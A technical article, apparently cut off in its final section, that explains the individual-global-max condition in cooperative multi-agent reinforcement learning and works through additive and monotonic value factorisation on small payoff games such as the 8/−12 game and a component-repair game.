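# The individual-global-max principle in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and where it fails

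## Background: training a team together and letting its members act apart

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment and gives them a single reward for the whole team. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, mention self-driving vehicles, traffic signals and the interacting parts of a factory as settings for such problems.

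The individual-global-max (IGM) principle requires that when each agent in such a team picks the action with the highest value under its own learned function, the combined choice is one with the highest value under the team's value function. The condition is attractive because it lets agents learn together and then act separately. It does not guarantee good play, and teams built around it can miss their best combination of actions for several different reasons.

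### A shared task with private views

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) presents a benchmark of skirmishes in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The state is the full situation at a given moment. Each agent receives only part of it, an observation covering what its own unit can perceive. All agents then choose an action at the same step, and the list of these choices is the joint action. The environment moves to a new state, the team receives one reward, and every agent gets a new observation.

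A single observation is often a poor guide, since an enemy that has just walked out of view is still there. An agent therefore keeps its history, the record of its own past actions and observations, and its policy is a rule that turns this history into an action. A joint policy is a set of such rules, one for each agent. The agents' aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

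where r₀, r₁ and so on are the team's rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

The standard formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a tuple ⟨n, S, {A_i}, T, R, {Z_i}, O, γ⟩ with these parts:

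- n, the number of agents, and S, the set of states;
- A_i, the set of actions open to agent i, and Z_i, the set of observations it can receive;
- T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action;
- R, the reward function, which pays the whole team one number for a state and a joint action;
- O, which gives the probability of each combination of observations;
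- γ, the discount factor.

Some versions add a distribution over starting states or a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. "Markov" refers to T, because the next state depends only on the current state and joint action.

Private views make the problem hard. If every agent could observe the full state, a planner could solve the task centrally and give each agent its part of the answer. Because they can't, it has to choose a rule for each agent that maps histories to actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives a formula for the number of candidates. Two agents with two actions and two possible observations each have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps, about 1.07 billion over four, and more than 10¹⁸ over five. Real algorithms do not enumerate every policy, but the worst case is still roughly doubly exponential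 in the number of steps, and practical methods use approximations.

### The joint action value

Many of those approximations start from a function that scores joint actions. Write h = (h_1, …, h_n) for the joint history, meaning the histories of all the agents together, and a = (a_1, …, a_n) for a joint action. The joint action value is

Q_jt(h, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | h, a],

the return the team can expect if it takes a now, after h, and follows its policy from then on. If the later play is optimal, a team that always picks the joint action with the highest Q_jt plays as well as any team could that pooled its information.

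Finding that joint action by direct search can take too long. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions, and a program making a million evaluations per second would need almost three hours to compare them all for a single decision. If each agent could instead choose alone by comparing its own ten actions, the team would need only 100 evaluations. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the direct search intractable.

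Letting the agents choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, also reduces the count from a product to a sum. Amato points out that this requires either a central controller or communication while the team acts. The direct search has a similar problem, aside from the computation it requires, because Q_jt depends on every agent's history, which no agent acting on its own observations has.

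### Q-learning, alone and in a team

The methods in this field build on Q-learning, which learns action values from experience. An agent without teammates keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the value of each action a at each history h. When it takes a, receives reward r and arrives at the longer history h′, it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(h′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over its next actions a′. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target. If the estimate was 2, the reward 1 and the best next estimate 5, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the target is 5.5 and the new estimate 2.35. The greedy action is the one with the highest estimate. An agent that always took it might never discover a better one, so the behaviour policy (the rule that generates the training data) is usually ε-greedy, meaning that the agent takes its greedy action with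 probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. In all but small tasks, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, and training reduces the squared difference between estimate and target.

Applying Q-learning directly to joint actions would require searching 10¹⁰ possibilities every time the team acts and again at every learning update, because the target contains a maximum over joint actions. The usual network design makes this maximum easy to compute for a single agent by producing one output per action, but a network for the ten-agent team would need 10¹⁰ outputs.

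One option is to use independent learners, which each run Q-learning on the shared reward and treat their teammates as part of the environment. This is simple and scales well, and Rashid and colleagues report that it is often a surprisingly strong baseline. But each agent's environment keeps changing as its teammates learn, so the single-agent convergence guarantee no longer holds.

The opposite approach is to treat the team as one agent with everyone's observations and a combined set of actions. The obvious objection is the size of the combined problem. Sunehag and colleagues found another when they tried this approach on two-player maze tasks, where the central learner could end up with one active player and one "lazy" one. They suggest that once one player has learned something useful, the other's experiments interfere with it and lower the team reward, so training pushes the second player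 towards doing nothing. They compare this to a two-player football team, rewarded by goals scored, in which the weaker player learns not to shoot.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most current work uses a compromise, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm may use every agent's history and action, and often the true state as well. During execution, each agent acts on its own history alone. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the extra information is available, so the learning algorithm need not be limited to what each agent can use when acting.

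Amato traces the idea to planning research on Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, and observes that nobody seems to have defined it formally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for cooperative problems and describes it as a design principle rather than one algorithm. Two families of methods follow it. In one, each agent has an explicit policy, and a central value function evaluates the agents' decisions during training. The other, value factorisation, builds the team's value from separate components that the agents can use on their own after training. The IGM condition belongs to this second family.

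### Utilities and the mixer

In value factorisation each agent i has a utility, Q_i(h_i, a_i), a function that scores its own actions from its own history. A further component, the mixer, combines the utilities of the chosen actions into one number:

Q_tot(h, a) = f(Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, Q_n(h_n, a_n)).

Q_tot is the method's model of the joint action value Q_jt. In the simplest case, the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, f is a sum.

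In each training step, the algorithm draws a stored experience, which consists of the joint history, the team's joint action, the reward, and the next joint history. Each agent's network computes the utility of the action that agent took, and the mixer combines these utilities into Q_tot. For the target, each agent finds its own greedy action at the next history, the mixer combines the corresponding utilities, and the algorithm discounts the result and adds the reward. It then adjusts all the networks at once to reduce the difference between Q_tot and the target. No agent receives a reward of its own. Instead, the team's error passes back through the mixer, which determines how much of it reaches each agent. After training, the agents act greedily on their utilities without the mixer.

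When Q_tot is a sum of per-agent terms, no agent's term depends on what another agent does, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. Sunehag and colleagues observe that separate greedy agents therefore choose exactly what a "central arbiter" maximising the sum would choose. This is also why computing the maximum in the target takes 100 evaluations instead of 10¹⁰. The agents' joint choice maximises Q_tot, but whether it also maximises Q_jt depends on how well Q_tot approximates Q_jt, at least near the maximum.

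Only Q_tot is trained to match a target, so an agent's utilities need not predict reward. Adding 100 to every utility of one agent and subtracting 100 from every utility of another leaves the sum and both agents' greedy actions unchanged, but neither agent's utilities then resemble returns. Baisero, Bhati and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat a utility as only an ordering over an agent's actions.

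### The 8/−12 game

Even a very small game can cause difficulty. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019), the paper that named the IGM condition, uses a single-step game with two agents and three actions each. We call it the 8/−12 game, after its two non-zero payoffs. Rows are agent 1's actions, columns are agent 2's, and each cell is the team's reward.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
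|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The game has no hidden state and lasts one step, so the joint action value of each cell is its payoff. A single decision-maker choosing among the nine cells would try them all and settle on (A,A). The solution is also easy to write down for two agents, since each needs a utility that ranks A first.

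The hard part is learning that ranking. A is excellent if the partner also plays A and terrible otherwise, while B and C are harmless unless the partner plays A. Against a partner who picks at random, A loses 12 two times out of three, compared with one time in three for B. An agent that has to give A a single score, regardless of what its partner does, therefore has reason to make that score low.

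Exploration does not easily repair this. Suppose both agents favour B and explore with ε = 0.1, so each plays A one time in 30. On average, in 900 plays they choose (A,A) once, but exactly one of them plays A 58 times, and each time the team loses 12. To move from (B,B) to the best cell, both agents must switch to A at once.

To remove the exploration problem, Son and colleagues trained with ε = 1 for 20,000 steps. Every cell came up often, so a failure would reflect what a model can express, not which actions were sampled. Later papers keep the table but change its numbers. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) raises the 8 to 12, and Tao and colleagues replace two of the zeros with 3 and 5, so that (B,B) and (C,C) also become tempting.

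Hu and colleagues argue that a one-step, nine-cell game like this can occur as a local coordination problem in any state of a larger task. Son and colleagues' larger test has the same structure. In their version of predator and prey, predators move about a grid, and the team earns a reward of 1 when two or more catch a prey together but is penalized when one catches it alone. A larger penalty makes staying away look more sensible for each predator.

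## What the condition requires, and what it does not promise

Son and colleagues gave the IGM condition its formal definition. Take a joint action value Q_jt and a joint history h. Utilities Q_1, …, Q_n satisfy the IGM condition for Q_jt at h if

argmax_a Q_jt(h, a) = ( argmax_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) ).

Here argmax means the action at which a function is largest, not the largest value itself. The left side is the best joint action, found by searching over joint actions, and the right side lists the best action each agent finds in its own separate search. The condition requires the two sides to be equal.

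Son and colleagues say that such utilities, when they exist, factorise Q_jt at h. A task is factorisable if a single set of utilities does this at every joint history. The same set has to work at all of them because an agent acting alone cannot see its teammates' histories. Whether a given set of utilities satisfies the condition is a separate question from whether the task allows any set that does.

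Utilities can meet the condition and still predict rewards badly. In the 8/−12 game, QTRAN, Son and colleagues' training method, gave agent 1 the utilities 3.84, −2.06 and −2.25 for A, B and C, and agent 2 the utilities 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. Both agents rank A first, so the condition holds. The utilities add up to 8.00 for (A,A), which is the true payoff, but to 6.13 for (A,B), where the true payoff is −12. That error of about 18 does not change the agents' choice, because 6.13 is still less than 8.

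### Equal sets, or one set inside the other

Son and colleagues wrote the condition as if each function had a single best action. Baisero and colleagues restate it with sets, so that it also covers ties:

argmax_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1) × … × argmax_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) = argmax_a Q(h, a).

Now argmax stands for the set of all maximising actions, and × is the Cartesian product, the set of all lists that take one member from each set. If both agents rank B and C equal first, the product contains (B,B), (B,C), (C,B) and (C,C). The equality requires every combination of the agents' greedy actions to be a best joint action, so the team picks a best joint action however its members break ties. It also requires every best joint action to appear among those combinations.

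Tao and colleagues require only that every combination of the agents' greedy actions be a best joint action. They write ⊆ ("is contained in") where Baisero and colleagues write =, because Q_tot may have more maximisers than the utilities do. For example, suppose two agents each choose X or Y, and the mixer returns the smaller of their two utilities. Agent 1 scores X at 1 and Y at 0, while agent 2 scores X at 1 and Y at 2. Then Q_tot is 1 at both (X,X) and (X,Y) and 0 elsewhere, but greedy agents choose only (X,Y). The subset condition therefore holds, but the equality fails because (X,X) is also a best joint action.

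The subset version is enough for a team that only has to act. The equality matters for stating exactly which functions a model can represent, and Baisero and colleagues use it to define an IGM-complete model as one that can represent every joint value function that meets the condition and no others. The choice of version affects which tasks count as factorisable only when several joint actions tie for best. If the joint function has a single maximiser, the two versions agree. Each agent always has at least one greedy action, so the product of the agents' greedy-action sets is never empty, and a non-empty subset of a one-member set must equal that set.

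### Three joint functions

Neither version settles which joint function the utilities have to agree with. There are three candidates, which papers often blur:

- the optimal joint action value, usually written Q*, which is the return the team can expect if it takes a joint action now and plays optimally afterwards;
- a learned estimate of Q*, which some methods train as a separate network with no restriction on its form;
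- Q_tot, the number that the mixer computes from the utilities.

Q* is determined by the task and is unknown outside small examples, while Q_tot and the unrestricted estimate of Q* are learned. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps all three separate. When it computes a training target, it uses Q_tot only to choose the next joint action and takes that action's value from the unrestricted estimate. Simpler methods train only Q_tot and use it as the estimate too.

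The main definitions differ accordingly:

| | Joint function in the condition | Relation to the agents' greedy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Q_jt | equal, one best action each |
| Baisero and colleagues | any joint value function | equal sets |
| Hu and colleagues | Q_tot | equal, one best action each |
| Tao and colleagues | Q_tot | greedy combinations contained in the set of maximisers |

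When the condition refers to the optimal value, satisfying it means that the team plays optimally, but when it refers to Q_tot, it means only that the agents' individual greedy actions together maximize Q_tot, which is a learned estimate. Hu and colleagues accordingly describe the greedy joint action as optimal with respect to the learned Q_tot.

A method can satisfy the condition without having learned anything about the rewards. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the usual factorisation methods satisfy it throughout training. They therefore satisfy it before the first reward arrives, when the weights are still random. Suppose that in the 8/−12 game the untrained utilities for actions A, B and C are 5, 1 and 0 for agent 1 and 0, 4 and 2 for agent 2, and the mixer adds them.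 Q_tot is largest at (A,B), where it equals 9, and greedy agents choose (A,B). The condition holds, but the team receives a reward of −12.

Training improves on this but may not reach the optimum. After training on uniformly random play, Son and colleagues' additive model had utilities of −2.29, −1.22 and −0.73 for agent 1 and −3.14, −2.29 and −2.41 for agent 2. The greedy actions are C and B, and the sum is largest at (C,B), where it is −3.02 but the actual payoff is 0. The agents' greedy actions again maximize Q_tot, but the maximum of Q_tot is not at the best cell.

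Baisero and colleagues describe IGM as a consistency property between individual and joint action selection that "does not by itself provide optimality or convergence guarantees". They also note that solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve in exponential time. A designer can satisfy IGM by adding the agents' individual values together, so it would be surprising if satisfying it were enough to solve such a problem.

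### Accuracy without consistency, and the other way round

A model can also match every payoff exactly while its utilities violate the IGM condition. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen with a mixer that has no restriction on how it combines utilities and is trained on data from a fixed, uniformly random policy. In the 8/−12 game, suppose both agents have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The nine pairs of utilities are all different, so an unrestricted mixer can assign the correct payoff to each pair. Q_tot then equals Q_jt in every cell and the training error is zero, but each agent still picks C because 2 is its largest utility, so the team misses the best joint action even though Q_tot identifies it.

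With both properties the agents' greedy actions are optimal, and there is also a guarantee for approximate models. Suppose the condition holds for Q_tot, and Q_tot lies within δ of Q_jt at every joint action. Write ā for the greedy joint action and a* for the best one. Then

Q_jt(ā) ≥ Q_tot(ā) − δ ≥ Q_tot(a*) − δ ≥ Q_jt(a*) − 2δ,

so the team gives up at most 2δ. The middle step is the only one that uses the IGM condition.

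This guarantee is often too weak to be useful, and the agents do not need full accuracy. It is enough that any joint action that maximises Q_tot also maximises Q_jt. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) considers the corner of the 8/−12 game in which each agent has only the actions A and B. The best-fitting additive model is wrong by 8 in every cell, and the monograph presents this as a failure that no amount of data corrects. This is right about the values, but the agents still choose the best action. The fitted values are 0 for (A,A), −4 for each mismatch and −8 for (B,B), so greedy agents choose (A,A) and receive the full 8. The bound above allows a loss of up to 16.

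Adding C back changes the result, even though C has the same payoffs as B. With a uniformly random partner, A's average payoff falls from −2 to −5.33, while B's rises from −6 to −4. The best additive fit now ranks A last, and the team ends in a cell with a payoff of 0. Errors in Q_tot matter when they move its maximum, and we cannot judge from their size alone whether they do.

### Any table with one best cell is factorisable

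Despite these failures, suitable utilities exist for the 8/−12 game and for every one-step game in which exactly one joint action has the highest reward.

Let a* = (a*_1, …, a*_n) be the best joint action, and give each agent i a utility of 1 for a*_i and 0 for everything else. Each agent's only greedy action is then its part of a*, so the product of the greedy sets equals the set of best joint actions, {a*}, as the condition requires. This holds however large the penalty for miscoordination is, because the argument does not depend on the other payoffs. In the 8/−12 game, both agents get the utilities 1, 0 and 0. Garrido-Merchán uses the same utilities for the two-action corner to show that a joint value function can meet the IGM condition even when no monotonic mixing of utilities reproduces it.

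The exception is a table with tied best cells, which may have no suitable utilities under the equality. Under the subset version, a one-step table with ties still has suitable utilities, because one can pick any of the best cells and apply the same construction to it.

Son and colleagues remark that one-step matrix games always satisfy the condition. They tested three methods on 310 random tables, each with three actions per agent and payoffs drawn from a continuous range between 0 and 1. Ties therefore had probability zero, and all 310 games were factorisable. QTRAN found the best action in every game. VDN, which uses additive mixing, and QMIX, which uses monotonic mixing, both matched it in 114 games. In 177 games they did equally badly and worse than QTRAN, and in the remaining 19 one of the two did better than the other. Suitable utilities existed in every game, so a lack of them cannot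 explain any of these failures.

The construction can't be used for learning, because it starts from the best joint action, which the team is trying to find. It shows that requiring suitable individual utilities to exist is a weak condition in small payoff tables. The condition is harder to meet in longer tasks with private observations, because each agent's utility depends only on its own history, while the right action may depend on what a teammate has seen.

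### How the condition differs from a Nash equilibrium

In the 8/−12 game, a team that has settled on (B,B) receives a payoff of 0. If agent 1 alone switches to A, the payoff falls to −12, and if it switches to C, the payoff stays at 0. The same is true of agent 2. (B,B) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

*Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines Nash equilibrium for teams. Let J(π_i, π_−i) be the expected return when agent i follows policy π_i and its teammates follow π_−i. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if J(π_i, π_−i) ≥ J(π′_i, π_−i) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i. The paper measures distance from equilibrium as the most that any single agent could gain by deviating. This gap is zero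 for (B,B), although the team's return is 8 below the maximum.

The game's equilibria are (A,A) and the four cells where neither agent plays A. The other four cells pay −12, and from each of them either agent can raise the payoff by switching actions. From (A,B), for example, agent 1 can move to B and raise the payoff to 0, or agent 2 can move to A and raise it to 8. Garrido-Merchán explains that in any game with a shared payoff, agents that change one at a time, and only when the payoff rises, must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they started and who moves first.

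A best joint action is always an equilibrium, since no deviation can beat the maximum. So if the utilities satisfy the IGM condition for the optimal joint value, the greedy agents are at an equilibrium with the highest payoff. The reverse does not hold, because utilities that rank B first put the agents at an equilibrium but violate the condition for Q_jt. Checking that (B,B) is an equilibrium requires only the payoffs in its row and column, which do not include (A,A), whereas checking the IGM condition for Q_jt requires knowing the largest of all nine payoffs.

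If the condition refers to Q_tot, IGM does not even guarantee an equilibrium. The untrained utilities 5, 1, 0 and 0, 4, 2 led to (A,B), which satisfies the condition for Q_tot but is not an equilibrium of the real game.

Garrido-Merchán describes factorisation as a device for selecting an equilibrium, which fits additive models well. When Q_tot is a sum and each agent has one favourite action, the game with Q_tot as its payoff has exactly one equilibrium, because each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do. Training replaces a game that has five equilibria with a model that has one. The agents then coordinate easily on the model's equilibrium, but the IGM condition does not guarantee that this is the best equilibrium of the real game.

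### Four places where a team can miss the best joint action

Garrido-Merchán recommends checking a factorised team against a centralised planner on the same task. The comparison shows how much the team is losing but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. A more flexible mixer does not help when the task has no suitable utilities, and more exploration cannot fix a model trained to maximise the wrong quantity. There are four possible causes to check.

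Some tasks are not factorisable, meaning that no set of utilities meets the condition at every joint history. A one-step table with a unique best cell is always factorisable. Tied optima can make a task unfactorisable under the equality version of the condition, and private histories can do so under either version.

**Representation.** Suitable utilities may exist even when the model cannot express the joint function they have to come from. The additive model in the 8/−12 game is an example. It cannot match all nine payoffs, and under uniform random play the sum of utilities with the smallest squared error does not have its maximum at (A,A), although other sums do, such as the one with utilities 1, 0, 0.

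A model that can represent the right answer may still not learn it. Baisero and colleagues say that IGM-completeness, the ability to represent every function that meets the condition, removes one source of suboptimality, and that the quality of the resulting policies then depends on the learning dynamics. Tao and colleagues give examples in which QPLEX, a method designed to be IGM-complete, has several suboptimal stable points in training. These are joint actions that stay greedy under further training once they have become greedy, so the team's final joint action depends on where training started.

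**Objective.** Even if the first three all go well, the team can still choose a joint action with a lower expected return, because its utilities rank actions by some other measure. Sun and colleagues describe RMIX, a variant of monotonic mixing that uses conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose one joint action returns 8 for certain and another returns 20 or −2 with equal probability. The second has the higher mean, 9 against 8, but a team that scores actions by the worst half of their outcomes compares −2 with 8 and chooses the first. Its utilities may still satisfy the condition exactly for the function it was trained on.

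## Additive and monotonic mixing, worked on a small game

The mixer mainly determines what a factorised model can express. VDN adds the agents' utilities together. QMIX, its best-known successor, combines them with a more flexible function that never decreases when a utility increases. Both methods satisfy the IGM condition for Q_tot by construction, yet both missed the best cell of the 8/−12 game in Son and colleagues' experiment. The game's arithmetic suggests they missed it for different reasons.

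### A sum and a monotonic network

VDN's sum has no parameters of its own and ignores the true state, even when it is available during training. Raising any agent's utility by one unit raises the sum by one unit, so every agent's network receives the same error signal. The sum also cannot represent cases where the gain from switching actions depends on what teammates do. If agent 1 switches actions, Q_tot changes by the difference between agent 1's utilities for the two actions, whatever its teammates do.

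Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, argue that agents can act separately without a full sum. They require only that

∂Q_tot/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i,

which is monotonic mixing. The size of the gain from a switch may now depend on what the teammates do, but its direction may not. If agent 1's utility ranks A above B, Q_tot cannot be lower for A than for B against any combination of the teammates' actions.

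QMIX enforces this through its network design. Each agent has a recurrent network that takes in the agent's current observation and previous action, keeps a running memory of these inputs, and outputs the agent's utilities. A mixing network then combines the utilities of the chosen actions into Q_tot. All its weights are non-negative, so raising a utility cannot lower Q_tot. Its biases, the constants that each layer adds, may have either sign.

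Separate networks called hypernetworks produce the mixer's weights from the true state. Each applies a linear layer and then takes absolute values, which keeps the weights non-negative. A simpler design would feed the state into the mixing network alongside the utilities, but the non-negative weights would then prevent Q_tot from falling when any state input rose. With hypernetworks, the state can change the mixer in any way, and Q_tot has to be monotonic only in the utilities. Rashid and colleagues cite an earlier result that a network with non-negative weights can approximate any monotonic function as closely as desired.

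### Both imply the condition, and it requires neither

The proof for monotonic mixing starts from any joint action a and changes one agent's action at a time. Replacing agent 1's action with one of its greedy actions does not lower Q_1 and leaves the other utilities the same, so Q_tot does not fall. Repeating this for agents 2 through n gives a combination of greedy actions ā with Q_tot(ā) ≥ Q_tot(a). Since a could have been any joint action, ā maximises Q_tot.

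This proves the subset version of the condition. Equality can fail if the mixer is flat somewhere, as in the earlier example of a mixer that returns the smaller of two utilities. Equality holds for a sum because lowering any one term lowers the total, so a joint action maximises the sum exactly when every agent's action is greedy. Both proofs concern a single time step, so they still hold if the mixer changes from one state to the next.

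The 8/−12 game shows that the converse is false. The utilities 1, 0 and 0 from the previous section satisfy the condition for the payoff table, yet no sum of utilities reproduces the table. A sum would make agent 1's gain from playing A instead of B the same whatever agent 2 does, but in this game agent 1 gains 20 when agent 2 plays A and loses 12 when agent 2 plays B.

Monotonic mixing also fails to reproduce the table. Since (A,A) has a higher payoff than (B,A), a monotonic mixer would have to give agent 1 a higher utility for A than for B. It would then have to score (A,B) at least as high as (B,B), but their payoffs are −12 and 0. Rashid and colleagues call monotonicity sufficient but not necessary for the individual-global-max condition. They also observe that QMIX cannot perfectly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. Later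 methods aim to cover every function that meets the condition.

Since the agents need only the right maximum, what matters is which imperfect fit the model adopts.

### The best sum ranks A last

Under uniformly random play, all nine cells of the 8/−12 game come up equally often, so training minimises the unweighted sum of squared errors over them. The best additive fit for each cell is its row mean plus its column mean minus the mean of the whole table.

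The row means are the average payoffs against a random partner, −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C. The column means are the same, and the overall mean is −40/9 = −4.44. The fitted value is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22 for (A,A) and −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56 for (B,B). Cells where exactly one agent plays A get −4.89. The best cell, (A,A), has the lowest fitted value. Each agent ranks B and C tied for first, and the team earns 0 whichever they pick.

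The additive fit is poor in every cell. Its total squared error is 455.1, compared with 462.2 for predicting −4.44 in every cell. Adding utilities removes less than 2% of the error because the payoff in this game depends almost entirely on the combination of actions.

VDN's trained values are close to this fit. Son and colleagues' model gave (A,A) a value of −5.42 and the four cells without A values between −3.63 and −3.02. Its total squared error was 457.7, within 1% of the minimum, so the agents avoided A because of the objective, not because training failed.

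If the prize were x instead of 8, A's row mean would be (x − 24)/3, which exceeds −4 only if x is greater than 12. The best sum therefore has its maximum at the best cell only when the prize is larger than the penalty. This threshold is specific to uniform play, because a different behaviour policy would weight the cells differently.

### The best monotonic fit ranks A first

In the same experiment, QMIX learned utilities for A, B and C of −1.02, 0.11 and 0.10 for agent 1 and −0.92, 0.00 and 0.01 for agent 2. Its Q_tot was −8.08 in all five cells where at least one agent plays A and almost exactly 0 in the other four. It fits those four cells well, but it gives (A,A) the same value as the cells with a payoff of −12.

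The value of −8 is the average of those five payoffs, (8 − 48)/5. With the model rounded to −8 and 0, the best cell is off by 16 and adds 256 to the squared error. The four penalty cells are off by 4 each and together add 64, for a total of 320.

A monotonic model can do better by keeping (A,A) on top. Let Q_tot be 8 at (A,A) and −6, the average of the other eight payoffs, everywhere else. Each of those eight cells is now off by 6, so the total error is 8 × 36 = 288. Both fits are within reach of a very small mixer with non-negative weights. Writing q_1 and q_2 for the two utilities, they are:

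- Q_tot = −8 + 8·max(0, q_1 + q_2 − 1), with utilities 0, 1, 1 for A, B, C, which gives the fit that QMIX reached;
- Q_tot = −6 + 14·max(0, q_1 + q_2 − 1), with utilities 1, 0, 0, which gives the better fit.

In both cases Q_tot is high only if each agent chooses an action it favours, and the cases differ in whether that action is A. No other ordering of the actions gives an error below 288. For example, ranking A first for one agent and last for the other gives an error of at least 315.4.

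| Cells | Payoff | Best sum | VDN, trained | QMIX, trained | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8 |
| One agent plays A (4 cells) | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 | −6 |
| Neither plays A (4 cells) | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455.1 | 457.7 | 320.0 | 288 |

The monotonicity constraint prevents QMIX from fitting the payoffs exactly, but the best monotonic fit still has its maximum at (A,A), and agents trained to that fit would earn 8. Although Son and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure to the constraint, QMIX could represent the best joint action, and training settled on a worse fit. VDN's training came close to its best possible fit, but that fit has its maximum at the wrong joint action.

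The advantage of the correct fit is fairly small and depends on the payoff of (A,A). If that payoff is x, the fit with A on top always has an error of 288, because it matches x exactly. The fit with A at the bottom has an error of 0.8(x + 12)². The two errors are equal when x = √360 − 12, or about 6.97, which is just below the original game's payoff of 8. With a payoff of 6, the wrong ranking has the smaller error, 259.2, so even a perfectly trained monotonic model would not choose the best cell.

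QMIX also chose the wrong joint action in an experiment where the prize was well above the threshold. *QR-MIX* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) raised the payoff of (A,A) to 12, where the uniform-play errors are 288 for the correct ranking and 460.8 for the wrong one. But the agents explored with ε = 0.2, so once both favoured B or C, they tried (A,A) only about once in 225 plays. The rare prize then had little effect on the training error, and the comparison of uniform-play errors no longer applied.

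### A repair that only one agent should make

The monotonic constraint itself can also be the obstacle. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-step maintenance game in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two components have failed, and each has its own agent, which can repair it or do nothing. A series system needs both components to work, while a parallel system needs only one.

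The source defines the game in symbols. For illustration, suppose the repairs cost 1 and 2 and a system failure costs 100. The team should then repair only the cheaper component in the parallel system and both components in the series system.

| Joint action | Series payoff | Parallel payoff | Best sum, parallel | Best monotonic fit, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −100 | −100 | −75 | −100 |
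| Only agent 1 repairs | −101 | −1 | −26 | −2 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | −102 | −2 | −27 | −2 |
| Both repair | −3 | −3 | 22 | −2 |

The additive fit is off by 25 in every cell of the parallel game and assigns a profit of 22 to a joint action that costs 3. For an agent with repair cost c and failure penalty c_f, Bhustali and colleagues show that the preference for repairing is c_f/2 − c, which is 49 for agent 1 and 48 for agent 2. The formula is the same for both systems, so additive agents always repair both components. In the parallel system this costs 3, although repairing only component 1 would be enough and would cost 1.

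Monotonic mixing is far more accurate here than additive mixing but leads to the same choice. If repairing is better for agent 1 when agent 2 does nothing, a monotonic mixer cannot make it worse when agent 2 repairs. The best fit gives all three working outcomes a score of −2, for a total squared error of only 2. Each agent still ranks repairing first, because doing nothing is disastrous if the partner also does nothing, so both repair. This joint action is one of the maximisers of Q_tot, as the subset version of the condition requires, but it is not the best joint action in the game.

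The largest error in this fit is 1, so the bound in the previous section limits the loss to at most 2, and the team loses exactly 2. Small errors matter when several joint actions have nearly the same value and the mixer cannot separate them.

Bhustali and colleagues conclude that monotonic factorisation cannot represent the optimal joint action in the parallel system, but their proof shows only that it cannot reproduce the payoff table exactly. A monotonic model can rank repairing first for agent 1 and last for agent 2, and its greedy agents would then act optimally. But it would have to score "neither repairs" at least as high as "only agent 2 repairs", which would make its squared error at least 4,802. Minimising squared error under uniform play therefore tends to rule out such a model. The best fit here leads to the wrong joint action, unlike in the 8/−12 game, where a better fit would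 have corrected QMIX's choice.

### What redundancy costs in a longer task

Bhustali and colleagues also measured how much separate agents lose in a multi-step maintenance task. The system has four components, each with its own agent, and works as long as at least k of them function. Setting k = 4 gives a series system and k = 1 a parallel one, so lowering k adds redundancy. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and deteriorates at random. At each step, its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. The team's costs cover inspections, repairs, a fixed charge for intervening and the risk of system failure.

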